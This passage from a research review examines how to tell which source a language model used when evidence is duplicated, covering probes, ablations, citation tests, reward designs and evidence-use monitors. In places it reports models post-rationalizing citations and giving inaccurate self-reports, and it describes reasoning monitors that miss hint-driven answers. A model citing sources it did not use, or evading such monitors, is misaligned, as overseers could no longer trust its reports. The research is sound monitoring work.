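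Abbas and colleagues ran the corrected test on six models, using 800 questions from the benchmark ASQA with five retrieved passages each. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the labeled claims came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this rate generally rose with model size. Adding passages, some of which presumably repeated the same fact, made no clear difference. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 9.1% with one passage and 7.7% with ten.

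The size of the edit mattered much more:

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, from memory | Qwen2.5-14B answers that objected to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% | 43 |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% | 140 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% | 193 |

The last column counts answers that contain the planted value, the original value, and an objection that the source looks wrong. With the default edit, Qwen2.5-14B produced such answers in about a quarter of its records, while the other five models produced six in total. For example, when the passages put the last season of *Jersey Shore* in 2029, Qwen2.5-14B's answer gave that year but added that the dates seemed unusually high.

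Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages because they give the planted value. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither label fits well, because a model that detects the mismatch has evidently used both sources.

They conclude that the test measures "resistance to contradicting evidence" more than the source of an answer, and that the smallest edits come closest to measuring the source. The test can err in either direction. A model may use the original passage but reject an implausible edit, in which case the test wrongly attributes its original answer to memory. Or a model may answer the original question from memory but follow the edited passages when they contradict its memory, in which case the test wrongly attributes its original answer to the passages.

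### What the model knew and what it used

Abbas and colleagues also checked whether methods that use less compute and don't generate a new answer could predict these labels. They report the AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen claim from memory than to a randomly chosen claim from the passages. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Their best method compares the model's uncertainty about the next token with and without the passages, at the exact point where the disputed value appears in the answer. If the passages make little difference, the model had probably already learned the value.

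| Model | Claims from memory | AUROC, leave-one-out | AUROC, token-level contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 0.667 | 0.877 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 0.640 | 0.833 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 0.557 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 0.541 | 0.779 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 0.616 | 0.697 |

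The token-level contrast averages about 0.79, against 0.61 for leave-one-out. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507. They attribute the weak results for deletion to redundancy, whether the other copy of the information is in another passage or in the model's memory.

The better score, the token-level contrast, is also less useful than it looks. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value for 220 of the claims. When the passages were edited, it kept that value in only 29 of these cases and followed the edited passages in the other 191. Within this group, the contrast's AUROC falls to 0.651. Much of its success therefore comes from separating facts the model can produce without passages from facts it can't. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the score measures whether the model has this knowledge rather than whether it used it.

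The labels are also imperfect. Without the passages, the model could not produce six of the 35 claims labeled as coming from memory. Perhaps the passages helped it recall the value, or perhaps the original value was still visible somewhere. The labels record what a model does when its sources disagree, so a method that correctly identified the source of the *original* answer could still get a low score.

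### Giving two copies different values

Changing every copy of the figure tests whether the model used the documents or its memory. To compare the copies, an experimenter could change only the sentence, to 53,000 tonnes, and leave the chart at 48,000. Swapping the two figures and asking again would show whether the answer depends on the source or on which figure is more plausible to the model. If the model gives the chart's figure both times, the chart has more influence than the sentence when the two disagree.

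If the chart and the sentence conflicted, the chart-first and cross-checking models would both follow the chart, although only the cross-checking model reads the sentence. The test shows which copy a model would follow in a conflict, but the copies agreed in the original input, so the cross-checking model did not have to choose between them.

There is also evidence that conflict changes how models weigh repeated evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions with 15,058 documents, roughly balanced between the two sides. In one experiment, models answered without documents, then received up to ten that opposed their answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one.

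| Model | Answers changed, different documents | Answers changed, paraphrases | Documents needed, different | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns are averages over the answers that changed. Paraphrases changed more answers overall but took more documents to do it. Naphade compares this to the *illusory truth effect*, in which people rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it repeatedly.

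It is less clear that repetition persuades these models more than independent evidence does. On average, a question had fewer than five documents on each side, so if there were ten paraphrases, they had more chances to change the answer. The different documents also varied in quality. One sample listed as evidence that diamond mining does not help development is only a bibliography entry. The paraphrases were written by a language model and may have been clearer than text taken from web pages.

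Still, a model that read only the first copy and ignored the rest would not respond to further paraphrases. These models needed about two on average, which suggests that they combine copies to some extent, at least when the evidence contradicts their own answer. The effect may be much smaller without that contradiction. In Ross and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, going from one document to five paraphrases hardly changed accuracy.

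When Naphade then started the models with one document on each side before adding more, they changed their answers less often and needed more evidence to do so. For Llama-3.1-70B, paraphrases lost much of their influence, more than different documents did, although paraphrases sometimes remained stronger for smaller models. Llama was also 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document supporting that answer came first. So planting a contradiction to find out which copy a model relies on may change how much weight the model gives each copy.

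A test could avoid making the sources conflict by stating the same fact in different forms, such as "48,000 tonnes" in the chart and "48 thousand tonnes" in the sentence. The form of the answer might then point to a source. But a model could read the number in both and take its wording from one, so the result would be suggestive at best.

### Probes that read hidden states

If inputs and outputs can't show which source the model used, its internal activations might. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden states. What it learns depends on its training labels, and correct labels are hard to obtain for source attribution.

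Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid ambiguous labels by training only on cases with a single available source. They take a name from a Wikipedia passage and test whether the model can supply it without the passage. If it can, they delete the name from the passage so that the model has to answer from memory; otherwise they leave it in, and the model has to read it. On held-out examples of the same kind, the best probes reach an F1 (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording helps predict the source, but much less accurately than the probes do.

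When either the passage or the model's memory would be enough to produce the answer, Brink and colleagues find that the probe classifies 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. They infer that models usually use the context when both sources are available. They may be right, but these cases have no independent labels to check the probe against. In training, the passage contained the answer in every "context" example and in no "memory" example, so the probe could have learned to detect whether the answer is in the passage. No training example combined a fact the model knew with a passage that contained the answer.

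Brink and colleagues also paired questions that the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages, and the probe classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. When the unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's exact words, the probe was right only 72.4% of the time, and a more complex version only 54.1%, close to chance. Answers that appear in the passage therefore make the probe less accurate, although the simpler version still does much better than guessing.

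Prompts in which the context contradicts the model's memory provide better evidence for the probe. The planted answer is visible in every such prompt, so visibility alone can't explain the probe's predictions, and the model's choice of answer provides a label. The probe reached an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 on these prompts without training on any conflicts, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe trained on conflicts. Brink and colleagues argue that training on conflicts mixes up where an answer came from with how the model resolves a disagreement. Their probe avoids this in training, but its success here shows only that it can identify which source the model followed when the two disagreed.

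The hidden-state classifier in *The Attribution Blind Spot* is trained on a different kind of label, which marks whether a passage was in the model's training data. The labels are based on dates: Wikipedia text from before March 2017 counts as seen, and text from after February 2018 counts as unseen. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. The paper acknowledges that a model may read a passage from the context even if it saw the same passage in training. These labels are therefore less direct evidence of which source the model used than those of Brink and colleagues.

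Both sets of labels concern memory and context, but neither distinguishes between two copies in the same input, so even a perfect probe of either kind would not show whether a model used the chart or the sentence.

### Backup pathways inside the model

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal states. In *activation patching*, they replace some activations from one run with those from another and check whether the result changes. To test the chart, they could block the model's attention to it while leaving it in the input. But if the model then uses the sentence instead, the test shows no more than deleting the chart would.

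Models also have internal backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) disabled attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, while language models recalled facts. Another attention layer often compensated by increasing its effect. The paper raises the question of whether the layer that acted in the intact model or the one that took over is responsible for the answer. Earlier work had found similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small. *Heads* are the units that make up an attention layer.

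*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) identifies both findings as cases of pre-emption. It argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks, and cites as partial evidence that researchers can often remove many of a network's weights without much loss of performance. Any method that intervenes on one of many simultaneous causes, whether documents or neurons, can therefore miss real causes.

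In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, replacing the hidden state at the last token with the one from the run without the passage changed the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.01. The paper attributes this to later layers recovering the information from other positions. Adding noise to every position across a block of early layers lowered the AUROC by 0.26 to 0.41. Someone who had tried only the single replacement might have concluded that the layer was irrelevant.

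Internal backups are often incomplete, though, so disabling a component can still have a measurable effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compares two quantities for each attention head. The *direct effect* is how much the head's own output adds to the model's score for a token in the intact run. The second is how far that score falls when researchers disable the head. If a head contributes 2 points directly but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.5, other components have made up the remaining 1.5. Many heads in later layers showed this repair, but disabling them still had a small, noticeable effect.

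Of these tests, the direct effect comes closest to showing which source the model used, because it measures what a component contributed during a normal run. However, it measures the contribution of heads, not documents. To conclude that the model used the chart, a researcher would also have to show that the head's output carried information from the chart and not from the sentence, and earlier layers may already have combined the two.

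### What models report about their sources

Asking a model which source it used is much simpler than testing it, but the answer can be wrong. Models most often report their sources through citations. In experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages.

To test citations, Wallat and colleagues asked Command-R+, a model built for retrieval, a question and picked a short phrase from its answer that had a citation, such as "Carl Weathers" for the actor who played Apollo Creed. They then added the phrase to a document that did not support the claim, in this example one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and asked again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model also cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document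 was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues interpret these citations as *post-rationalized*, meaning the model answered from memory and then looked for support. The test shows that the model matches citations to words, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. In the Carl Weathers example, the model cited two of the original documents as well as the planted one, and it may have read the answer in those two.

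Asking the model directly does not work much better. Naphade gave Llama-3.1-70B all the documents for each of 200 questions and asked which one would affect its decision most if removed. Its choice matched the leave-one-out result for only 26% of the questions. That is a poor result, but leave-one-out is a questionable measure when several documents make the same point.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked ten vision-language models for reports that are easier to check. They gave each model two inputs and asked for its answer, along with what it would have answered from each input alone. They then checked these reports by giving the model each input alone. The table shows the reported and tested shares of cases in which either input alone led to the same answer as both together.

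| Task | The two inputs | Either is enough, reported | Either is enough, tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a function | text and image with the same information | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Maximum flow in a network | text and image with the same information | 88.3% | 54.6% |
| Film genres | plot summary and poster | 28.6% | 19.6% |
| Driving questions | two sets of three camera views | 41.3% | 59.3% |

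In the parity and flow tasks, the inputs are copies by design, and the models overstated how far they could substitute one for the other. They may have been describing the inputs, which do contain the same information, rather than their own ability to read each one.

On the driving questions, by contrast, models' reports matched the annotated evidence more often than the test did. Annotators had marked which camera view held the evidence, and only one of the two sets included that view. When a model reported a single set, that set contained the marked view 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when the test singled one out. But there were only 55 questions, and a model can recognize the relevant view without having based its answer on it. Javadov and colleagues note that the test can't identify a single source when both inputs reproduce the answer. A truthful report that either input would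 have been enough doesn't identify a single source either.

Asking for a report also changes what the model does. Among the eight open-weight models, the request lowered task performance by a median of 3.6 percentage points, and by 18.4 points on maximum-flow problems when the models had both inputs. Some answers changed even when the inputs stayed the same. Javadov and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to models asked for a report, which may use their inputs differently from models that only answer.

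## What do misleading labels do to monitors?

No test reliably shows which of two agreeing copies of evidence a model used, but developers still need labels to test and train evidence-use monitors. Many rely on ablation labels. A made-up example, with no measured data, shows how large the resulting error can be.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 evidence items, and 500 of them state facts that the answers depend on. Of these 500, 400 state a fact that appears nowhere else in the input, and 100 state one that has a copy. An experimenter removes each item on its own. The answer changes for all 400 unique items but for only 20 of the 100 with copies. (This 80% survival rate is in line with the masking experiment on long PDFs, where 76–94% of answers survived.) The experimenter then labels 420 items "used" and 580 "unused".

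A monitor that detects fact dependence perfectly would flag all 500 fact-dependent items. But 80 of those are labeled "unused", so its measured precision would be 420/500 = 84%. Since 580 items have that label, its measured false-positive rate would be 80/580 = 13.8%. All 80 apparent mistakes come from treating the labels as ground truth for fact dependence.

A second monitor flags an item only if its fact appears once in the input. It flags the 400 unique items and none of the 100 with copies.

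| Measure | Perfect monitor of fact dependence | Monitor that rejects duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 500 | 400 |
| Precision against the ablation labels | 84% | 100% |
| Recall against the ablation labels | 100% | 95.2% |
| False-positive rate against the ablation labels | 13.8% | 0% |
| Accuracy against the ablation labels | 92% | 98% |
| Share of fact-dependent items found | 100% | 80% |

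Anyone choosing between the two on these labels would pick the second, which misses a fifth of the items that matter. A monitor trained on the labels could become more like the second, because scoring an item lower whenever its fact appears twice reduces the training error. It can learn this from the input alone, without learning anything about how the model reached its answer. If an operator then used it to catch answers that the documents don't support, it would raise false alarms about facts that the documents state twice.

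The error grows as copies become more common. If c is the share of fact-dependent items with a copy and s is the share of those that survive single removal, the perfect monitor's precision is 1 − cs. With s still at 80%, precision falls to 60% if half of the items have copies.

### When single removal gives the right score

None of this is a mistake if the monitor's job is to find necessary items. The 80 disputed items are unnecessary, so the perfect monitor of fact dependence is unsuited to that job, and its 80 extra flags are real errors. Noticing duplicates is a legitimate part of the job, because a second copy often makes an item unnecessary.

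An editor who has to withdraw one document might want to know whether an answer would stand without it, and removing only that document tests this directly. But the resulting labels hold for only one removal at a time. Someone who deleted every item labeled "unused" to shorten the input could delete both copies of a fact and lose the answer.

The result becomes misleading when a system uses it as evidence of something else, such as whether the answer is grounded in the document at all.

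### Withholding answers that have two sources

As Yuan and colleagues describe it, EVICT, a 2026 method by Varun Kotte, masks the region of a page that a vision-language model cites, repeats the question, and withholds the answer if it has not changed. An unchanged answer looks like a guess, but it may also have a second source.

Yuan and colleagues did not run EVICT, but they worked out what it would do in their masking experiment if the model always cited the gold region. EVICT would withhold any correct answer that stayed correct under the mask, because the answer would count as unchanged. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it would withhold 86% of correct answers with a copy (25 of 29) but only 16% of the controls (8 of 51), so the answers with the most support would be withheld most often.

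These rates are based on 29 answers whose inputs all contained a copy by design. If a fifth of the correct answers in a collection had a copy in the input, the same two rates would mean withholding about 30% of correct answers overall (0.2 × 86% + 0.8 × 16% = 30%).

The assumption about citations is a bigger limitation. When Qwen2.5-VL drew its own boxes, only 18% of the 99 usable ones overlapped any place where the fact appeared. Masking a box in the wrong place usually doesn't change the answer, whether or not the fact has a copy, so poor localization would outweigh the effect of redundancy. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues draw no conclusion about deployed systems. The 86% is best understood as what would happen if the model located evidence correctly and the test stayed the same.

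According to Yuan and colleagues, the EVICT paper warns that the test "will spuriously signal evidence-independence" when evidence is duplicated. It also advises against using the test on questions about charts, where most of the answers that survive masking are correct.

### Re-scoring citations from 91 systems

Labels can be wrong about copies of evidence even when no ablation is involved. MMDocRAG, for example, counts citing a copy as an error if the copy isn't on its gold list. For one question, the gold evidence is a picture of a table comparing language models, and a text passage restates the table's overall scores. GPT-4.1 cited both, which gave it a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.67. Counting the passage as valid raises the F1 to 1.00.

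The opposite error occurs when the gold list contains two copies. A system that cites only one of them has all the information it needs, but the benchmark counts the other as missed. The system's precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, which again gives an F1 of 0.67.

Yuan and colleagues re-scored the published outputs of 91 systems on 200 questions to correct both errors. Their scoring accepts any quote that states a needed fact by itself. It also counts a gold quote as found if the system cited either that quote or copies that cover its facts. The average F1 rose from 0.533 to 0.601, and some systems' scores changed a lot.

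| System | Input | Original F1 (rank) | F1 with copies credited (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | text and images | 0.736 (1) | 0.790 (1) |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | text and images | 0.646 (9) | 0.697 (19) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | text and images | 0.645 (10) | 0.695 (21) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | text | 0.629 (20) | 0.765 (4) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | text | 0.608 (30) | 0.708 (9) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | text | 0.570 (49) | 0.702 (16) |

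Among the 65 systems that originally scored at least 0.5, the correction reversed 238 of the 2,080 pairwise orderings (11.4%). About 59% of the reversed pairs had differed by at least 0.01 under the original score, so most were not near-ties. The reversal rate was higher, 18.4%, among the 34 systems that had scored above 0.6.

Most of the change in ranking comes from the change to recall. Accepting valid quotes outside the gold list, without changing recall, hardly affects the ranking. Systems gain credit under the original score for citing every copy of the evidence. Claude-3.5-Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini cited about five quotes per question, whereas the fine-tuned Qwen models cited two or fewer and lost credit for stopping once they had enough evidence.

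Which ranking is better depends on what the citations are for. A reader checking one claim needs only one good source, but an auditor looking for every place a figure appears has reason to prefer the original recall. However, the gold lists are too incomplete to serve the auditor's purpose well.

The share of orderings reversed, 11.4%, also depends on who identifies the copies. Claude provided these labels, and applying the human reviewers' corrections lowers the rate to about 10%. With labels from two smaller vision-language models, the rates were only 2.9% and 8.6%. Those models missed 24 and 13 of the 49 copies that Claude had found in a different medium from the original, which may partly explain their lower rates.

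### Rewarding a model for needing one region

Bad labels distort test scores, and they can also change the model if they are used in training. *Evidence-RL* (2026) trains vision-language models to base their answers on the image, using a reward based on removing visual evidence. For each sampled answer, the method replaces the internal image features of an "evidence region" with the average of the neighboring features and measures s, the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability.

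It also does this for three other regions of similar size, chosen at random away from the first, and calculates a margin:

m = tanh[ (s for the evidence region − average s for the other regions) / (standard deviation of s for the other regions + ε) ],

where ε is a small constant. The reward is approximately the score for correctness multiplied by

g(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(m / 0.2)],

plus a small bonus of 0.1m. An answer that relies heavily on the evidence region has m near 1 and keeps almost all of its credit for correctness. If disturbing that region has no more effect than disturbing the others, m is 0 and the answer keeps half.

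The formula has no term for a second region that would support the same answer. Suppose the training image is a page containing the plant's chart and the sentence that restates it, with the chart as the evidence region. A model that reads the chart but can fall back on the sentence will give the same answer when the chart is removed. Removing a control region that happens to cover the sentence won't change the answer either, because the chart is still there.

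When evidence is redundant, all the measured drops are small, so noise determines how the chart's drop compares with the average for the other regions. If the chart's drop is a fifth of a standard deviation above that average, g is about 0.88, and if it is a fifth below, g is about 0.12. A model that could not read the sentence would be unable to answer without the chart, so it would reliably get full credit. The reward therefore favors a model that ignores the backup evidence.

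This effect may be weak in practice. *Evidence-RL* uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Halving the reward for every correct answer in a group would still leave the correct answers ahead of the wrong ones. The distortion matters mainly when training has to distinguish among correct answers, which is the purpose of the margin.

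The training data are also photographs from COCO, a dataset of images with labeled objects, and restated facts should be less common in them than in reports. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on nine benchmarks from 61.2 to 67.1. The way the reward treats redundant evidence did not prevent that gain.

Photographs can also contain redundant evidence. In a picture of three dogs, hiding one can change the answer to "How many dogs are there?" but not to "Is there a dog?", because two are still visible. In the paper's diagnostics, disturbing the evidence region had more effect than disturbing the random regions for 63.4% of counting questions but only 55.0% of questions about whether an object was present. The paper links the weak training signal on presence questions to their yes-or-no format. Redundant objects could also contribute, but the paper does not separate images with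 one such object from images with several.

### Requiring "Unknown" when the answer is still visible

Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, train a model to decline when its evidence is missing. For each question, a vision-language model first lists key phrases, such as "man's shirt". A detector scores every region of the image against those phrases, and all regions above a threshold become the evidence set. A text-recognition step adds regions that contain writing. The training data then include three versions of each example:

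- the original image, for which the model should give the answer;
- the image with the whole evidence set masked, for which it should reply "Unknown";
- the image with irrelevant regions masked, for which it should still answer, so that it doesn't learn to decline whenever it sees a mask.

Masking every region that matches the question handles copies better than masking only one. But the method selects regions by how well they match the question's wording, not by whether they establish the answer. In the plant example, a phrase like "total output" might match the chart and the sentence but not the two half-year figures. A reader could still work out 48,000 tonnes from those figures, but the masked page would be labelled "Unknown".

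A model that gave the right total from that page would get the worst possible score for its answer. On masked images, Xu and colleagues subtract a penalty for any concrete answer and a second, larger penalty if the answer is correct, so a correct answer is penalized more than twice as heavily as a wrong guess. That makes sense if a correct answer can come only from memory or luck, but when the evidence is still visible, it penalizes the model for reading the page correctly.

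A missed copy also ends up among the "irrelevant" regions, and another part of the reward penalizes the model for pointing to those regions when the page is unmasked. The training then discourages the model from citing the copy when everything is visible and from answering with it when the other evidence is masked.

Xu and colleagues drew on benchmarks that include ChartQA (charts) and DocVQA (scanned documents), where a value could realistically be stated more than once in the same image. They list occasional detector errors as a limitation, but they don't report in the main paper how many masked images still show the answer.

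One of their tests suggests that leftover copies of the evidence were not the main reason the trained model failed to decline. The model declined 64.1% of the time when they masked the evidence regions that human annotators had marked, and 61.4% of the time when they replaced the whole image, which removes every copy. If many of its answers to masked images had relied on leftover copies, it should have declined more often after a full replacement. This doesn't rule out bad labels in training, since different people and tools marked the training evidence, but any damage was too small to prevent benchmark accuracy from rising from 92.0% to 94.0% on DocVQA and from 74.4% to 82.1% on ChartQA.

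*Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) chooses which image patches to mask by measuring their effect on the model's response. It first selects examples whose responses depend on the image as a whole. This step works even when a fact appears twice in the image, because removing the image removes both copies. It then masks the patches that most affect the same measure. If two patches contain the same fact, each could have little effect while the other is visible, so this second step can overlook both.

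### How researchers validate monitors

A monitor's published score can also depend on how its test set treats redundant evidence. *LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) presents a white-box monitor that checks whether an answer follows from the retrieved text. The monitor averages the model's hidden states over the answer's most informative words, then measures the *Mahalanobis distance* between that average and a single vector representing all the retrieved text. This distance gives extra weight to differences in directions where the data normally vary little. The monitor flags the answer if the distance exceeds a threshold.

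For each benchmark, Yu and colleagues built 2,000 examples, half labeled "faithful" and half "hallucinated". They made the hallucinated half by replacing the retrieved text with text that contradicts it. The labels therefore record what the experimenters did to the input, not whether removing an item changed the answer. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical questions, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-3-8B.

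Copies do little harm in this test, because replacing the whole context replaces all of them, and the monitor does not try to tell one passage from another. But the labels measure whether the text supports the answer, not whether the model used the text. If the model answered from memory and the text happened to agree, the example would still count as faithful. Wallat and colleagues distinguish correct citations from faithful ones, and by that distinction such an answer is correct but not faithful. Yu and colleagues do not count how many answers the model could have given from memory or how many facts appear more than once.

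Redundancy could matter more in their harder test, which also includes "partial" evidence. For HotpotQA, they made these examples by deleting one of the two supporting documents and labeled the result unsupported, without checking whether the remaining document was enough. One document sometimes appears to be enough, as in seven of the 51 HotpotQA questions for which Jain and Vedam removed each supporting passage in turn.

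The monitor also did worst on partial evidence. On HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.86 for separating faithful from partial examples, compared with about 0.99 for separating faithful from contradicted ones. If a seventh of the partial examples were fully supported, even a perfect monitor could reach only 1 − (1/7)/2 = 0.93, since it would have no basis for ranking those examples below the faithful ones. Mislabeling at that rate could therefore explain some of the shortfall, but not all of it.

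The paper is also inconsistent about partial evidence. The test labels answers with only partial evidence as unsupported, so the monitor should flag them. But in one example from an error analysis, the answer is that a therapy reduces mortality, while the text it is based on mentions only that 100 patients took part in an evaluation. The monitor rejected this answer, and the paper counts the rejection as a false positive.

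Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, use a second model as the monitor. It reads the first model's written reasoning, rather than its internals, and judges whether the answer came mainly from text or from the image. The questions are math problems shown entirely inside an image. They add a line of text that suggests a wrong answer, for example by attributing it to a Stanford professor, and keep only problems that the first model gets right more than half the time without the hint.

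They then sample ten answers with the hint and ten without it, and compute

total effect = Pr(hinted answer | hint) − Pr(hinted answer | no hint).

If a model gives the hinted wrong answer in six of ten samples with the hint and one of ten without it, the total effect is 0.5. The hint accounts for the wrong answer in at least five of the ten samples, but the model might have given the sixth anyway. The method handles that overdetermined case by treating the total effect as a lower bound across samples instead of deciding what caused each answer.

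The study always pairs a wrong hint with an image that shows the problem correctly, so the text and the image never support the same answer. This makes the labels clearer, for the same reason that value substitution does. In an ordinary report, though, a caption usually agrees with its chart. If the hint had been correct, removing it would often have changed nothing, and the total effect would have been near zero whether or not the model had read the hint.

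These results concern cases where the hint and the image conflict. Models trained to reason at length mentioned the hints more often, so a monitor that was looking for hints could detect them more easily. A monitor that had to compare the text with the image without being told about hints did worse on these models, because their long explanations could make an answer taken from the hint look as if it came from the image. How well either monitor would do when the hint and the image agree is unknown.

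A benchmark can also lose redundant cases through filtering. DocAttriBench masks each element on a single gold page and keeps the one whose removal makes the answer least likely. It then discards ambiguous cases, including some where the page repeats the information. Yuan and colleagues traced 145 of their annotated questions through this process. The benchmark kept 68% of the questions with no copy of the evidence anywhere in the document but only 37% of those with one, which lowered the share of questions with copies from 21% to 12%.

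They did not have the filtering logs, so they can't show that the filter caused the whole difference. They found that the boxes the benchmark kept were accurate, so the remaining labels may be good. But a monitor tested on those labels faces about half as many redundant cases as the original questions contained, and its score will be weaker evidence of how it handles those cases.

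## How should a dataset label redundant evidence?

The easiest way to deal with redundant evidence is to leave it out of the dataset. The builder can also label sets of items instead of single items, search for copies automatically, or write the documents so that the number of sources for each fact is known.

### Leaving redundant cases out

*DocAttriBench* leaves them out. It draws on eight existing collections of questions about documents and contains 295,554 examples, each with a box around the part of the page that supports the answer. To place the box, a program divides the page into elements such as paragraphs, tables and pictures, then masks each element in turn. The score of element Q is

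Δ(Q) = log ρ(page with Q masked) − log ρ(full page),

where ρ is the *perplexity* of the answer, which rises as the model finds the answer's words less likely. This is single-item ablation with a graded score. A Δ of 0.1 means that the probability of a typical token in the answer fell by about 10%.

The element with the highest score becomes the label if its score is at least 0.1 and exceeds the second-highest score by a set margin. If a page held both the chart and the sentence from the plant example, masking either one alone would leave the answer about as likely as before. Both scores would be close to 0, so this filter would drop the question.

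The labels that remain are mostly accurate. On a sample from DocVQA, one of the source collections, 98.9% of the boxes that passed the filter matched a box drawn by human annotators. In a separate check of 1,600 examples, masking the box made the answer less likely in 98.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 88.9% for InternVL2.5-8B. The Qwen result was almost guaranteed, because the same model had been used to select the boxes by this measure. The InternVL result is better evidence because that model was not used to select them.

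The check also casts doubt on the threshold. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, masking a random region of the same size lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.232, more than twice the 0.1 drop an element needs to pass. A few random masks that happened to cover the evidence may account for much of this, and the margin over the runner-up gives some protection. But a score just above 0.1 is weak evidence that the answer depended on that particular element.

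The filter's main drawback is that it disproportionately removes questions whose evidence has a copy. In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues described earlier, the benchmark kept 68% of the questions without a copy but only 37% of those with one. The gap appears for every type of evidence. For tables, the benchmark kept 13 of 23 questions without a copy and 1 of 8 with one.

This is only an association. The filter examines one page at a time, so it can't detect a copy on another page. Documents that repeat a fact on other pages are probably also more likely to repeat it on the same page. The fact's key number or phrase appeared in at least two blocks of text on the marked page for 50% of facts with copies on other pages and 16% of the rest.

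Because the model receives only one page, a surviving question is not redundant for the model if the only duplicate of its evidence is on another page. The benchmark's inputs therefore probably contain even fewer redundant cases than the 37% suggests. A monitor could treat every duplicated fact as unused and still score well, because the benchmark contains so few of the cases where ablation labels are least reliable. Yuan and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report which cases a masking filter removes, which would at least make the gap visible.

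### Labeling sets of evidence

Fact-checking research had a way to record alternative evidence years earlier. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) collected 185,445 claims and asked annotators whether Wikipedia supported or refuted each one. The annotators also grouped the sentences that justified their verdict into sets. Each set is meant to be enough by itself and to contain no unnecessary sentences, and a system has to return only one complete set. These are minimal sufficient sets, except that a human reader decides what is enough.

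The annotation guidelines illustrate this with the claim "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732." Sentence 1, which calls him a politician and soldier, counts as one set. Sentences 2 and 3 together form another, because one describes his military command and the other gives his date of birth.

However, sentence 1 as printed contains no birth year; text processing may have removed the dates in parentheses after his name. Based on the printed text, the sets should be {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which makes sentence 3 necessary, but under the guidelines' labels no sentence is necessary. A single mistake about whether a set is sufficient can therefore change whether a different item is necessary. Running a model on each set alone is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

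Missing sets are a more common problem. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia, with no time limit, for evidence on 1% of the claims. The ordinary annotators had found 72.36% of it. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", the experts added 34 sentences, mostly about his films. Some of these omissions were intentional, because annotators were following guidelines to "just select the first" of several equally relevant entries. This rule is reasonable for checking a claim, but it discards the copies that a dataset of redundant evidence needs.

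One remedy is to review the evidence that systems return. After the competition described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), volunteers reviewed evidence that the competing systems had submitted. For 618 claims, they found 308 new evidence sets, of which 280 were single sentences. The sampling favored claims that many systems had got wrong, so these counts don't show how many sets are missing overall.

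The competition's main score required the right verdict and at least one complete evidence set. It didn't penalize extra sentences much, if at all. The system in second place had an evidence precision of 22%, while one with 92% came fourth because it found a complete set less often. This score suits a system that has to justify a claim, but it would be too lenient for an evidence-use monitor, because a monitor that flagged every item would always include a complete set.

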